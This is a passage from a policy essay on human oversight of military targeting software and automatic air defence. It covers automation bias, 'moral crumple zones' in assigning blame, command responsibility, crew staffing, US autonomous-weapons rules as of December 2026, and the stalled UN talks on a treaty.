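Armies can also use the computer to check the person. Software could interrupt a crew about to fire on an aircraft that is climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, and make them look again. This would use the computer's strength while leaving the decision to attack with the crew. The crew would still need a way to override a false warning, since an enemy could imitate an airliner.

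Some critics object to letting software choose people to kill even if it makes few mistakes. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a human being must consider the decision to kill someone, however low the error rate. An army that accepts this argument should also not be satisfied with an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a name belongs to a man. The argument does not apply to a gun that shoots at an incoming missile, because no person is the target.

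Requiring a human may also create an illusion of control. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 civilian government policies and concluded that people often cannot do the oversight they are assigned. The policies can then make a dangerous system look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

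Green's remedy suits weapons well. An army could test its crews with false targets in realistic exercises, and refuse to count a crew as a safeguard if it catches almost none of them. It would not always have to scrap the weapon when a crew failed. A ship's gun might still be acceptable over an empty sea, provided that the captain justified it by the limits on where it could fire and stopped citing the sailor at the console as a safeguard.

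Delay can kill defenders. In 1987, the USS Stark's Phalanx gun was on standby when two Iraqi missiles approached. It never fired, and 37 sailors died. Requiring careful approval of every burst would put more ships in that position. This is a strong reason to permit automatic defence when an attack is likely, but not to leave it on in airspace full of airliners. It also does not apply when the target is a building that could be struck the next day.

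It is therefore reasonable to require human approval for most attacks, but not for those made by the fastest defensive weapons. If a law required approval for every attack, ships would be unable to defend themselves in time or, more likely, sailors would approve everything. If the law instead required only "appropriate" judgement, without further detail, commanders could rush the review of buildings as targets, as if they had no more time than a crew facing an incoming missile.

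### Who takes the blame

A nominal human role can also protect an institution. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this effect in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

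One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The aircraft's speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but much of the public discussion treated those errors as the whole explanation. The automation had also left them with an unfamiliar emergency and almost no warning, as one would expect from Bainbridge's work.

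The shootdowns only partly fit her idea. Iran's account of Flight 752 fits it well, but investigators in the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases concentrated on the captains, who held real authority, and Russia blamed a machine for Flight 8243. Across these cases, official blame seldom reached the people who had opened the airspace, bought the equipment or set the pace. Who or what was blamed at lower levels depended on what suited the institution.

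On paper, the law on command responsibility works against this tendency. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew about the crimes, or had reason to know in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The principle also exists in customary law, so it applies beyond the court's member states.

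But the doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A machine cannot commit one, and an operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires. Without an underlying crime, the doctrine does not cover a commander who trained the operator badly or ignored a faulty IFF system. Military discipline and internal inquiries then determine who is held responsible for the deaths, and the operator can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures elsewhere in the system.

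Prosecutors can also charge a commander for their own order, for example if the commander knowingly approved an attack on civilians. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for guilt, though not simple negligence. The Dutch convictions over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 did not depend on identifying who fired the missile. But they offer limited guidance for regular armies, because the court found that the defendants had no right to take part in the fighting.

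States can also compensate victims when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Compensation helps the victims, but does little to change consoles or training unless it comes with findings about the cause.

Allied armies have yet to turn these principles into everyday procedures. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the policies of Australia's allies on AI targeting and offers five draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine arrives. Drafts like these could require officers to record who chose the automatic mode, the age limit for intelligence and the number of targets. Such a record would not make a mistaken attack a crime, but it would make it harder for an inquiry to examine only the person who approved the last step.

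### What better control would ask of armed forces

Design changes are the easiest to order, because they don't depend on soldiers staying alert for years. A display can show an aircraft's climb beside its label, warn that IFF is missing replies and distinguish new evidence from evidence the computer has already used. These features mostly require money, testing time and a willingness to let operators criticise a design before engineers finish it. A lock that prevents a launch without outside approval is a greater handicap in battle. It makes more sense beside a busy civilian airport than for an isolated unit that may lose its communications under heavy attack.

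Better training requires time in the job, which armies find harder to give. An army that moves people to new posts every couple of years has to teach the same lessons repeatedly and keeps little of the skill. Hawley's doubts about what adequate training would look like are a reason to test crews regularly instead of relying on classroom hours.

Attention starts to fail after about half an hour of an uneventful watch. If operators alternate half an hour at the screen with half an hour on other work, each provides four hours of watching in an eight-hour shift. One seat then needs six people a day instead of three, before any allowance for leave or illness. Doubling part of the crew is a serious demand on a small ship or battery. A unit that doesn't have enough people could restrict the automatic mode to short periods, with its most alert operators on duty.

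Reviewing ground targets takes many staff hours, but not many compared with the hours the software saves. Reviewing 1,000 buildings in a day at half an hour each takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A 20-person targeting cell using Maven could add all of them and still be far smaller than the 2003 cell of more than 2,000 people that Probasco described. The comparison is rough, because those staff also did other work and skilled reviewers are scarce. Still, it suggests that a hurried review usually reflects a choice about how to use the time the software saves.

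A second reviewer is worth adding only if they have separate evidence, and both reviewers need permission to slow the campaign. An officer who may reject any target but must approve 300 by midnight has less control than one who may leave the list unfinished. Giving reviewers this permission would cost no money, but commanders would have to accept fewer strikes and defend that to superiors who may measure success by the number of strikes.

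### American rules in December 2026

The main American policy is a Pentagon directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Its strictest safeguard is a review by senior leaders before development. Toh explains in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025) that this review applies only to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current version of the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks and found that it did not radically change the original 2012 policy.

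A weapon can stay out of the stricter category without losing any of its abilities. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already work fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The person in the loop may therefore be there only because of an order, and another order could remove that person in the middle of a war.

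CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives the deadline as early September. No replacement seems to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how a rapid rewrite of the directive would protect American and allied forces. He worried about shorter testing, faster fielding and weaker human judgement. Shorter testing may matter most, because the directive currently requires evidence that a weapon works under realistic conditions. The 2003 shootdowns showed how poorly suited a system can be to a war that differs from its tests.

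Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Contracts with suppliers are a weak way to set such limits, because another company may accept the Pentagon's terms. Congress has begun to take part. The defence act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the relevant committees, although Toh points out that the act doesn't restrict those waivers. LawAI, a legal research institute, found that drafts of the next year's act also contain provisions on autonomous weapons.

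U.S. law has two separate rules on missile defence. According to the summary in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the older one has barred the government since 1987 from supporting command systems that could start firing without an "affirmative human decision", but only for strategic defence against ballistic missiles in their boost or post-boost phase. In those phases the rocket's engines are still burning, or it is releasing its warheads. People sometimes take this for a general rule about air defence, but it does not cover Patriot, which attacks missiles near the end of their flight.

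The rule could become important if the United States builds interceptors in space to hit missiles soon after launch. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so an officer might be able to approve a defence but would have little time to question the warning. The law requires an "appropriate level of authority" but doesn't specify what that officer must know. A decision could therefore comply with the law without meeting any of Bode and Watts's three conditions.

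The newer rule, part of the 2025 act, covers more weapons. Under *Chapter 551* of the U.S. Code, only federal officers, federal employees or members of the armed forces may decide to engage in missile defence that physically destroys a target. The definition includes action against aircraft as well as missiles. The rule is more naturally read as barring contractors from making the decision, because the section's heading and other provisions concern privately run and subscription services. Read alone, it could seem to bar computers too, but the section never mentions automatic modes, and a soldier who switches one on could plausibly count as the person who decided.

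### The UN talks and the gap around targeting software

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. Before the November 2026 review conference, the ICRC urged the convention's expert group to adopt its draft text, which the ICRC considered a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August the heads of the UN and the ICRC called the conference "the clearest path available" to such rules.

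Opposition from major powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Delegates gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to work on an instrument and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework.

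The wording grew weaker during the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a text shown at about 2:00 that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone. The newsletter openly favours a treaty, and some of its account of Russia's motives is second-hand, but the final mandate matches the result it describes. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. The mandate gives the experts a text to produce, but any member can still block a binding result in 2028.

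Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither the United States nor Russia joined the resulting treaties. A similar treaty could set a clear standard for its members and put some pressure on manufacturers, but it would not bind the largest users of these weapons unless they joined.

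Even a strong treaty might not cover the software used in Gaza and Iran. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what an instrument would mean for "algorithmic warfare". The answer depends largely on how it defines autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and the UN guidance that JURIST cites is similar. A decision-support system that proposes a building for an officer to approve falls outside both definitions, however little the officer checks.

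Negotiators could define human intervention more narrowly, for example by counting an approval only if the person had the means to judge the target. This would close an obvious loophole, but it would be hard to verify from outside, because the same program can support a careful review or a careless one. It would also bring ordinary intelligence software into a debate that has already stalled. Separate rules for decision support, with limits on the age of data and a requirement to keep records of rejected targets, would be easier to check in an investigation.

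The existing laws of war apply whether or not a treaty covers the software. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. Russia is right that these duties already exist, but they don't specify how much checking is feasible when a commander has ordered 1,000 strikes in a day. A more specific rule could help with that.

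The United States has acknowledged part of the problem in its voluntary 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers decision-support systems as well as weapons and calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias. The declaration has no means of enforcement. CSIS, a think tank, goes further and proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring a program like Maven under the same testing and review as a missile. CSIS mainly aims to help the armed forces adopt autonomy, so its proposal would not necessarily slow strikes.
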